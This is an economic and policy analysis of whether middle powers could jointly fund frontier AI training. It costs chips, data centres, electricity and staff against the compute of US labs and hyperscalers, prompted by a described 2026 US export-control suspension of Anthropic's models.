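# Whether middle powers could pool enough money, chips and power to train frontier AI

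## What a pooled project would have to match, and why governments ask

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A handful of American companies, known as frontier labs, build the strongest ones. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Chinese developers are some months behind. Middle powers are states other than the United States and China that have substantial economies and technical capacity, such as the members of the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia. No middle power controls a frontier lab, since Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. In a pooled project, several of these governments would share the cost of the chips, buildings, electricity and staff needed for a frontier model, and all of them could use the result.

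The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argued that "AI bridge powers" could develop competitive frontier models if they shared computing infrastructure, talent and data. On 4 June 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, published a national AI strategy, which Djuric (2026), in *Canada bids to lead middle powers in AI sovereignty race*, described as a bid to lead the middle powers. On 12 June, the US government gave the other governments an urgent reason to pay attention.

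### The June 2026 cut-off

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and its more limited public version, Fable 5. The order was an export control, which Washington had previously applied to AI chips but not to models. It covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that it understood the reason for the order to be a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards, and that it had reviewed the technique and thought it minor.

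The department lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. The US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW.

The direct damage was small. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) noted at the time that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model of comparable ability, stayed on sale throughout, and that open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone may download and run) were only months behind. But governments were alarmed by how easily they could lose access. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries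 less than two weeks before the order. They all lost access at once because of a dispute that had nothing to do with them.

The European Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, responded by calling for cooperation on developing frontier AI (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to form a consortium with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK and pool their computing capacity (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

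### Who would join

Lists of likely partners vary. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave more thought than most to which governments would stay in once the United States began to object. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates the cost of a joint project at roughly $500 billion over four years and names the EU, Canada and Australia as the members that could come together on short notice. These three make up the core coalition. The wide coalition adds the UK, Japan and South Korea.

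Leicht would start with Europe, which has the largest economic and fiscal base, and Canada and Australia, which have room for data centres. Adding Britain, Japan and South Korea would make the coalition much stronger on paper, since Britain has research talent and a capable civil service, and Japan and South Korea hold important positions in the semiconductor supply chain. Leicht leaves them out at first because he doubts they would reliably stay, and he thinks a partner that leaves halfway does more harm than one that never joined. All three need American security guarantees, and Washington could deal with each of them separately. For example, it could offer Britain large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls, and Leicht asks whether a British government would really refuse.

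There is some evidence of this kind of pressure. Japan and South Korea were early signatories of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. In August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft letter in which, as Brookings describes it, the State Department would tell signatories that they cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a middle-power AI project.

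Still, the two coalitions are less distinct than Leicht's list suggests. The EU also signed Pax Silica, in late June, and most of its members have the same American guarantees through NATO. Leicht counts defection as a risk even within the core, and wants members to commit most of their money and infrastructure irrevocably. He also expects the list to grow if American policy gets worse, and points to Canada as proof of how fast a close relationship can sour.

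### How a developer makes a frontier model

Work on a new model begins with experiments. Researchers train many smaller models to find out which designs and data mixtures work, and whether improvements at small scale hold at a larger one. They also use existing models to write synthetic training data. Some of the models they train are never released. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in an interview quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that developers do all this because they want to be sure of their methods before committing to a long and expensive training run.

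The main training run, or pre-training, comes next. The model processes an enormous body of text and other data, and at each step the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it predicts the next piece of text a little better. A frontier run uses tens of thousands of chips or more for months.

Pre-training gives a model broad knowledge, but much of its skill at long reasoning and at using a computer comes from the next stage, reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as repairing software, many times. A grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. This stage used to take little computing. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model of January 2025, it took 3.75% as much as pre-training, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025).

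Reinforcement learning is getting more expensive. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimated the best way to divide a fixed computing budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and found that reinforcement learning's share should rise from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Those models are tiny, and frontier labs do not publish their own split, so the result is better evidence of the direction than of the right share for a frontier model. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a recent Chinese model, also points towards more spending. It describes spending $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger version, whose score on a software-engineering test rose steadily with the money spent, from 58.4 to 72.6.

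*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, compares training a model to writing a book, and inference (running the finished model to answer requests) to printing copies. Writing the book costs the same however many people read it. This is the economic case for pooling, because members would share the large fixed cost of training and each pay for its own inference.

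The comparison is a good one, although inference doesn't happen only at the end. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, since the model has to produce all those attempts. Researchers also now hand much of their programming to AI agents, which run on inference too. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month. A pooled project could put off serving a billion customers, but it would still need inference for reinforcement learning and coding agents.

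*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three developers spent on computing for research and development with the cost of the final runs behind their released models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, of which 9.6% went on final runs. The share was 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai and 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong. A government that budgets only for the final run would therefore cover roughly a tenth to a quarter of the computing cost.

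A latecomer might be able to skip many experiments by reading the leaders' publications, hiring their staff or training on the outputs of their models. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's is not. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its video models. Without them it falls to about 12%, though Denain and Wu treat that as a lower bound. Three companies are too few to show whether latecomers can save this much, so it would be rash to plan on it.

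### From chips to FLOP, gigawatts and dollars

Developers measure the size of a training run by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication. The common measure for hardware is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, which can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision usual in training. Chips never sustain that peak, because they spend some of their time waiting for data and for each other. The fraction of the peak they achieve is called their utilisation.

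Take 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

100,000 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.40 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

The length of the run depends heavily on utilisation. At 20%, the same chips would need 200 days. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% for pre-training by the Chinese companies, which used an export version of the H100 with slower connections, and even lower utilisation for reinforcement learning.

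The computing power that a gigawatt (GW) of electricity can support depends on the age of the chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI ran about 386,000 H100-equivalents on 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million on 1.9 GW a year later. That is around 640,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt in 2024 and 900,000 in 2025. A site filled only with Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, would get more computing power from each gigawatt. Each Blackwell chip is worth about 2.3 H100s, and Leicht estimates that 3 million of them would need 5 to 6 GW, or roughly 1.3 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. The cluster in the example would draw about 0.15 GW at the 2024 ratio and 0.08 GW with only Blackwell chips.

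The cost of a training run depends on whether the chips are rented or bought. Renting the 100,000 chips for 100 days means paying for 240 million chip-hours, which comes to between $360 million and $720 million at the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assume. Buying the capacity is capital spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Leicht estimates that 3 million Blackwell-class chips, housed in data centres, would cost $275–300 billion. That is around $40,000 per H100-equivalent, so the 100,000-chip cluster would cost about $4 billion, though its owner could use it for years of further runs. Press reports of what a model "cost to train" usually give the rental figure, but a government that wants chips on its own soil has to find the larger sum up front.

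### Three different things to match

Arguments about whether middle powers could "build frontier AI" often go wrong because the two sides have different targets in mind.

The easiest target is a single past training run. The first model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates. Its successor, Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and was still the largest run Epoch AI knew of in July 2026. The cluster in the example could repeat that run in about 145 days. There may well have been larger runs since, because data on closed models has been scarce since early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The essay on the OECD's website says that frontier training costs remain within reach of mid-sized economies acting together. That claim is about matching a single past run, and for that target it looks right. The remaining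 practical questions are how many suitable chips the members already have, whether they could train one model on machines in several countries, and what developers with modest budgets have managed so far.

Matching a lab's whole research effort for a year is a much larger undertaking, because it includes experiments, failed runs and coding agents as well as the released model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and inference. If that split still held at the end of the year, OpenAI had about 850,000 H100-equivalents for experiments and training. That is more than eight of the clusters in the example, running all year. The company then planned to triple its computing budget in 2026, to about $50 billion. Whether a coalition could match one such year depends on public budgets, chip purchases and how soon it could find electricity for the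 chips.

To stay level with the frontier, a pooled project would have to do this every year as the target grows. Since 2020, the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year and the cost of training them 3.5-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The same report estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. On that trend, the largest training run would use about 25 times as much computing when the site opened as when construction began. Construction time and the leaders' pace matter more here than the money available.

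The lag between the frontier reaching some level and a follower reaching it also depends on whether one measures training scale or capability. A follower can be far behind in scale but much closer in capability, because it needs less computing power to reach a given ability once others have found better methods.

Leicht thinks that only this last target is worth the money. In his view, a "fast-follower", a developer that stays some months behind the leaders, solves the wrong problem. Importing American models is cheaper than building anything, as long as Washington allows access to the best ones. If Washington restricts access, followers can no longer see what they are supposed to imitate, and being second doesn't help.

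The June 2026 lock that prompted this dilemma was less severe than the dilemma suggests. It lasted nineteen days, and comparable models stayed on sale. A government that mainly fears such interruptions wants a fallback, and its own model would do for most purposes even if it trailed the best systems by some months. Leicht's conclusion holds if the gap between the best systems and the cheap alternatives becomes large and lasting. Winter-Levy and colleagues call that gap the "frontier premium" and treat its future size as an open question.

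## What American companies and labs spend on computing

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect their combined capital spending to reach $720–740 billion in 2026, far more than any government's AI budget. These four are hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres, and the leading American labs do most of their work on hyperscalers' chips. Most of the money has little to do with training frontier models, so the part a coalition would have to match is far smaller.

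### The hyperscalers' capital spending

All four companies reported their third-quarter results at the end of October. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their capital spending for the quarter at over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Guidance for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
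| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft lowered its guidance by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeds supply, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' combined spending will probably reach a trillion dollars next year, unless the industry deliberately slows down.

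Some of that future spending is already under contract. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of other obligations, mainly leases that have yet to begin. Together these come to $1.08 trillion and extend past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Meta is paying only a fifth of the $41 billion cost of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029.

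### What else the money pays for

Much of this spending is not for frontier AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, and the rest went to other businesses, such as retail and delivery. Meta uses AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. In early 2025 it expected most of that year's capital spending to go to this core business rather than to generative AI.

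The cloud divisions mostly serve outside customers. In February, Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said that most of the company's 2026 spending would go towards computing for Google DeepMind and for cloud customers, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. About half of Google's machine-learning capacity served its cloud business in 2025, and the company expected slightly more than half to do so in 2026. Google Cloud took in $30.7 billion in the third quarter, twice as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). A pooled training project would not have cloud customers to serve, so it would not earn this kind of income.

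Timing also distorts the comparison, because one year's capital spending is much more than one year's cost of computing. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that some of the hyperscalers' money secures future capacity, through leases and power contracts, or maintains existing systems. The assets also last for years. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The other 35% went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years.

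Adding the labs' own computing bills to the total would also be a mistake. Anthropic rents chips from Amazon and Google, so the same machines would be counted twice, once in those companies' capital spending and again in Anthropic's costs.

### From the world's chips to one lab's research

Counting chips avoids most of these problems. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running by then. The five labs with the most computing power had roughly 6.1 million of these, or a little under 40%. The rest probably went to smaller developers, open-weight models, recommendation systems, video generation and many other uses.

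Epoch AI gives the following estimates for December 2025. The ranges are ones it thinks 90% likely to contain the true figure.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, middle estimate | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own figure of 1.9 GW |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's total, and an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of 1.4 GW |
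| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's total, and an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its data centres in Memphis |

The quality of the evidence varies a lot. OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its capacity in gigawatts over several years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert that capacity into a number of chips. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia hardware on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumed that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia had sold shortly before. It then divided the added power among the chip types according to how much each draws. It is somewhat unclear whether the 1.9 GW covers only the computing equipment or the whole site, including cooling, and how quickly the newest chips came into service.

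As a check, Epoch AI took OpenAI's reported cloud bill for 2025, $16.3 billion, and calculated how many chips it would rent at the prices of the time. The result was 1.64 million H100-equivalents, very close to the first estimate. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate was 506,000 based on the bill and 384,000 based on power.

The figure for Anthropic is less certain because it is based on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, and OpenAI had an interest in how its competitor looked. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, yet it reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Growth late in the year could explain part of the gap, and so could cheaper chips, because Anthropic relies heavily on processors that Amazon and Google design. Some independent evidence supports the higher figure.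 Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which it built for Anthropic, held around 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Anthropic was renting from other sites as well.

Epoch AI estimated Google DeepMind's computing power by starting with the 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned, assuming that 69% of them were running, and assigning DeepMind 46% of those. Epoch AI acknowledges that the 46% figure involves a lot of guesswork, and anything from a third to two-thirds would be plausible. The estimate for Meta has the same weakness, because nobody outside the two companies knows how they divide their chips between their AI labs and everything else.

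(Epoch AI compares chips at 8-bit precision, while the figure of 10^15 FLOP per second for an H100 is a 16-bit one. Most AI chips are about twice as fast at 8 bits, so the choice makes little difference to the count.)

These totals include inference for paying customers, so the better comparison is with research compute, which labs use for experiments and training. For OpenAI, that is about half the total, or some 850,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models that year, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. That is 60% of its reported cloud bill of $6.8 billion. If its chips were divided in the same way as the money, it had about 700,000 H100-equivalents for research.

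Google DeepMind may have had around a million. The "Alphabet-level activities" line in Alphabet's accounts came to $16.8 billion in 2025 and consists mostly of shared AI research. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence because the line also includes staff, legal costs and philanthropy.

At the end of 2025, each of the three leading labs probably used between 700,000 and 1 million H100-equivalents for research, or about a twentieth of the AI chips then running in the world. That would be much easier for middle powers to match than spending of $730 billion a year.

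It is also a year old. Some outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 GW each by the end of 2026, around three or four times what they had a year earlier. According to Epoch AI, the chip company Broadcom shipped Google-designed processors equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than Google DeepMind's entire estimated capacity in December 2025.

### The labs' yearly bills

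Dollar figures are more recent than chip counts, largely because Anthropic's plan to go public required it to publish its accounts.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | $0.4 billion |
| 2024 | $6.8 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 2026 | about $50 billion (planned) | nearly $19 billion (January to September) |

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the company's 2026 figure in court testimony in the spring. The figure is a plan, and actual spending may differ.

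Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), including $5.6 billion in the second quarter. Spending rose to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

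That last jump overstates how much more computing Anthropic got. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about $5 billion of the third-quarter bill was for capacity on short-term contracts, which Anthropic told investors "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity on multi-year ones. The company bought this capacity because it had more customers than it had planned for.

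Those customers also paid most of the bill. Anthropic's revenue in the quarter was $17 billion. Governments would have to fund a pooled project through taxes or borrowing, at least until it had something to sell, so the research share is again the useful figure for them. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on research compute in 2025. If research remained half of its compute spending in 2026, it would spend about $25 billion on research compute this year.

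OpenAI's research and development expenses were $19 billion in 2025, and more than half of that was for staff and other costs besides computing.

### Renting and buying

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest from the four hyperscalers, Oracle, and a few specialist providers. Epoch AI found that the hyperscalers and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

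Renting computing power has let the labs grow much faster than their own funds would allow, because someone else pays for the buildings and chips in advance. Some suppliers also help with the financing. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists up to $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) concluded from Anthropic's case that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to the labs' growth.

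In return, the labs have to sign very long contracts. Anthropic's commitments for computing and infrastructure came to about $895 billion in the amended filing of 2 November, well above the total in Forlini's title, which she took from the first version a week earlier. Some of the contracts run for 20 years.

Renting computing from cloud companies also leaves a lab dependent on its competitors. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own AI products first when capacity is short. Anthropic has begun to lease data centres more directly, through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and power and manage the sites, and Anthropic pays them $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

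A pooled project would have a stronger reason to avoid renting from American cloud companies. Its members want a model that the US government can't switch off, and an American rental contract would leave them exposed to an order much like the one in June. They could rent from companies at home, but those companies would first have to buy the chips, probably backed by a government contract, so the coalition would still end up paying for new hardware.

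Renting computing power at short notice is expensive. In the spring Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for the Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI suspects the price includes a large premium. Rental prices across the industry had risen by about 30% since the start of the year.

Comparing a purchase with a yearly bill means spreading the price over the life of the equipment. Epoch AI now puts the New Carlisle campus, for example, at about 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 GW and $35 billion in capital costs. That is about $32 billion and 640,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt.

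Suppose that the price divides as Alphabet's spending does, with 65% for servers and networking that last six years and 35% for buildings. Suppose also that the buildings last 20 years, that the owner borrows at 4%, and that electricity costs $70 per megawatt-hour. One gigawatt would then cost, each year:

| Item | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $20.8 billion ÷ 6 years | $3.5 billion |
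| Buildings and power equipment | $11.2 billion ÷ 20 years | $0.6 billion |
| Interest | 4% of $32 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Electricity | 8.76 million MWh × $70 | $0.6 billion |
| Total | | $6.0 billion |

This is about $1.07 per H100-equivalent per hour. The total slightly overstates interest, since the debt would shrink over time, but it leaves out staff and repairs.

In August 2025, three-year rentals cost roughly $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent per hour, according to survey figures that Epoch AI used in its estimates. At those prices, renting the same capacity would cost $7.3–9.0 billion a year. Buying is a fifth to a third cheaper, about what one would expect given that a cloud company needs a profit.

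The saving depends on using the chips for a full six years. A project that wanted to stay near the frontier might have to replace them sooner, and replacing them after four years would raise the yearly cost to $7.7 billion and eliminate most of the saving. Idle chips would be just as damaging. An owner who kept the site busy only half the time would pay over $2 for each hour of use, and a coalition might well leave its chips idle while its members agreed on what to train.

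A site with newer chips costs more per gigawatt but provides much more computing power per gigawatt. Leicht's estimate for Blackwell-class chips implies a price of about $52 billion per gigawatt. On the same assumptions, such a site would cost around $9 billion a year and provide nearly twice the computing power of New Carlisle.

At New Carlisle's prices, OpenAI's research capacity at the end of 2025, 850,000 H100-equivalents, would cost about $43 billion to buy, or $8 billion a year. OpenAI also spent about $8 billion on research compute in 2025. The close match is partly luck, because OpenAI was paying rental prices on a fleet that was much smaller in January than in December, but it suggests that the method gives sensible answers. The yearly cost is about 1% of what the four hyperscalers are spending in 2026, although a coalition would have to find most of the $43 billion before its first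 training run.

### The largest known training runs

A single training run costs little next to these sums. Grok 4 is still the largest run Epoch AI knows of, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch gives no cost for it, so the following is a rough estimate. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so the run would take about 350 million chip-hours. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, it would cost between $520 million and $1 billion. The true cost could be higher, since reinforcement learning tends to keep chips less busy than pre-training does.

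The chips OpenAI had for research at the end of 2025 could have repeated the run in about 17 days. Older models took even less computing to train. In 2024 Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, using about twice as much computing as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Epoch AI estimates that a lab with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once.

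Grok 4 may be at the top of the list only because its competitors' training runs are harder to estimate. Most labs no longer publish the size of their models or the number of chips used to train them, but outsiders know enough about xAI's data centres in Memphis to estimate how much computing its runs use.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how they allocate their computing power, and includes a first snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. The company's filings have also made its spending much easier to follow, but dollar figures don't show how large any one model was.

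OpenAI's budget for research compute in 2026 is $25 billion. If final training runs took up roughly a tenth of that, as they did in 2024, they would cost about $2.4 billion. That would pay for two to five runs the size of Grok 4, or one run several times larger.

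## What a project at frontier scale would cost

Leicht's estimate of $500 billion over four years covers a whole organisation, including payments to keep voters' support. He calls it an informed guess and warns that his data-centre numbers could be far off. Most items in the estimate can be checked against other published figures.

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Blackwell-class chips, in data centres | $275–300 billion |
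| Payments to hold political support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Rented computing and existing supercomputers | $25 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Grid improvements and power generation | $10 billion |
| Electricity | $3 billion |
| Foreign AI agents, for 18 months | $3 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

Chips and data centres make up 57–59% of the total, so an error there matters more than an error anywhere else.

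### Chips and data centres

Leicht arrives at 3 million chips by assuming that the project needs about as much computing power as one large American lab had scheduled in June 2026, since it would do less inference but perhaps more research. That may be too little. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 GW each by the end of 2026, so the project would take four years to reach a capacity that each lab was due to have within months. It could devote more of that capacity to research, but Leicht expects the labs to keep adding capacity.

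The price comes to $92,000–100,000 a chip, including the chip's share of the building, or about $52 billion per gigawatt. Most estimates per gigawatt are lower. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives about $30 billion for a typical American site, counting all the power the site draws. The research firm Bernstein put a Blackwell site at $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), while Nvidia had given investors a figure of $50–60 billion.

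Bernstein's estimates have changed a lot since then. In June 2026, with memory prices rising steeply, it put the cost per gigawatt at $40.5 billion for Blackwell and $47.3 billion for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, as Bu Shuqing reported in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* By October its range was $34.6–39.5 billion depending on the chip, with Rubin at the top (Cailian Press, *海外研选*, 2026). Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, also gave $47 billion for Rubin. But his number of racks per gigawatt and his price per rack are identical to Bernstein's, so his figure is probably not an independent estimate. OpenAI's Stargate programme, a real project, is more expensive than Leicht's. Quartz (2026) reported that it had about 7 GW planned at a cost of over $400 billion, which is at least $57 billion per gigawatt.

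Leicht looks expensive per gigawatt partly because he assumes that each chip needs very little power. Bernstein's 2025 estimate allows a comparison per chip instead. It priced a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at $5.9 million, including $2.5 million for the physical infrastructure around it:

$5.9 million ÷ 72 ≈ $82,000 per chip

$35 billion ÷ $5.9 million ≈ 5,900 racks, or 427,000 chips, per gigawatt

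3 million chips ÷ 427,000 ≈ 7 GW, costing about $246 billion

On this basis his price is 12–22% above Bernstein's. He deliberately included a premium because the project would have to pay for construction expertise it lacked and compete with everyone else for the same chips. If a gigawatt still held as many racks in June 2026, Bernstein's later price for Blackwell comes to $95,000 a chip, and his price is no longer higher. His price per chip therefore seems about right, or perhaps a little low for a newcomer.

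His 5–6 GW is harder to defend and looks low. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 100,000 Blackwell chips and more than 200 MW in December 2025. At that ratio, three million chips would need more than 6 GW. Epoch AI's method gives a higher figure. To estimate the power behind all the AI chips sold, Epoch multiplies each chip's rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and everything else. Nvidia rates Blackwell chips at roughly 1 to 1.2 kW, so three million would need 7.5–9 GW, though a multiplier meant for all the world's chips may be too high for a new and efficient site. About 7 GW is a reasonable middle figure.

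The coalition's choice of location matters much less. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that computing equipment accounts for 70–80% of the capital cost of an AI data centre and sells at similar prices everywhere. So if construction, cooling and electrical systems cost 40% more than in the United States, the whole site would cost only 8–12% more.

### Renting, hiring and buying companies

Researchers would need chips to use before the new sites opened. Leicht sets aside $25 billion for this, partly to take over government supercomputers from the scientists who now use them and partly to rent whatever chips are available. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume a rental price of $10 an hour for a Blackwell chip, slightly below the lowest on-demand price they found in May 2026. At that price, spending the full $25 billion on rent would provide about 143,000 chips for two years, or 330,000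 H100-equivalents. That is enough for serious work, but only about two-fifths of the computing power OpenAI had for research at the end of 2025. A long contract would lower the hourly price but leave the project paying rent after its own chips arrived.

The staff budget includes $2.5 billion for seven founders, $10 billion for 150 senior researchers and $40 billion for 3,000 technical staff. Another $10 billion would compensate recruits for the unvested shares they gave up by leaving American labs. The total is $62.5 billion, which Leicht rounds up to $65 billion.

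His figure for the second tier, the senior researchers, is at least double what his own pay assumptions imply. At $5–8 million a year each, 150 people would cost $3–5 billion over four years. Correcting this brings the total staff cost to about $56 billion, or $14 billion a year. That is high but not absurd, given that OpenAI spent more than $9.5 billion on research and development in 2025, excluding computing.

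Most of it goes to the 3,000 technical staff, who would average $3.3 million a year. Leicht reasons that the project has no shares to offer, so it has to pay in cash what American labs pay in stock. But he also wants the member governments to own the company's equity and sell part of it to investors if the project succeeds, so they could promise some of it to the staff. Researchers would probably value this equity well below Anthropic's shares, but if it replaced half of the technical staff's cash pay, the project would save $20 billion.

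The $25 billion for acquisitions would buy roughly half of the middle powers' AI sector at close to its current valuation. Leicht names Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and several more specialised companies. He would absorb their teams into a new structure and drop their organisations and brands, which he thinks have lost credibility with top researchers. It's hard to see why that requires buying out all their shareholders when the project could hire the people directly. Buying Mistral would bring some data centres, but acquisitions still look like the easiest large item to cut.

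### Electricity, agents and political support

Three billion dollars for electricity looks like a mistake. Running 5.5 GW at full load for a year costs more than that, even at the fairly low price of $70 per megawatt-hour:

5.5 GW × 8,760 hours × $70 per MWh ≈ $3.4 billion

Electricity for the full fleet would cost $13.5 billion over four years, but the sites would not all run from the first day. If capacity grew evenly from the start, the bill would be $6.7 billion. Leicht's figure would be nearly right if the chips came into service evenly over the third and fourth years, because they would then use as much electricity as the full fleet does in one year. But then no site would open for two years, and he hopes the project could deploy a frontier model about two years after its launch.

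Electricity prices could also be much higher. Bernstein used $150 per megawatt-hour in its estimate of running costs, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that British industry pays about three times American prices. But data centres seldom draw their full power, and Epoch AI assumes an average load of 71% in its model of a gigawatt-scale site. Even at full load and Bernstein's price, four years of electricity would cost only $29 billion, about 6% of the whole budget. The $10 billion for the grid and power stations is separate. It covers only part of the generating capacity, because Leicht expects the sites to draw mainly on existing supplies.

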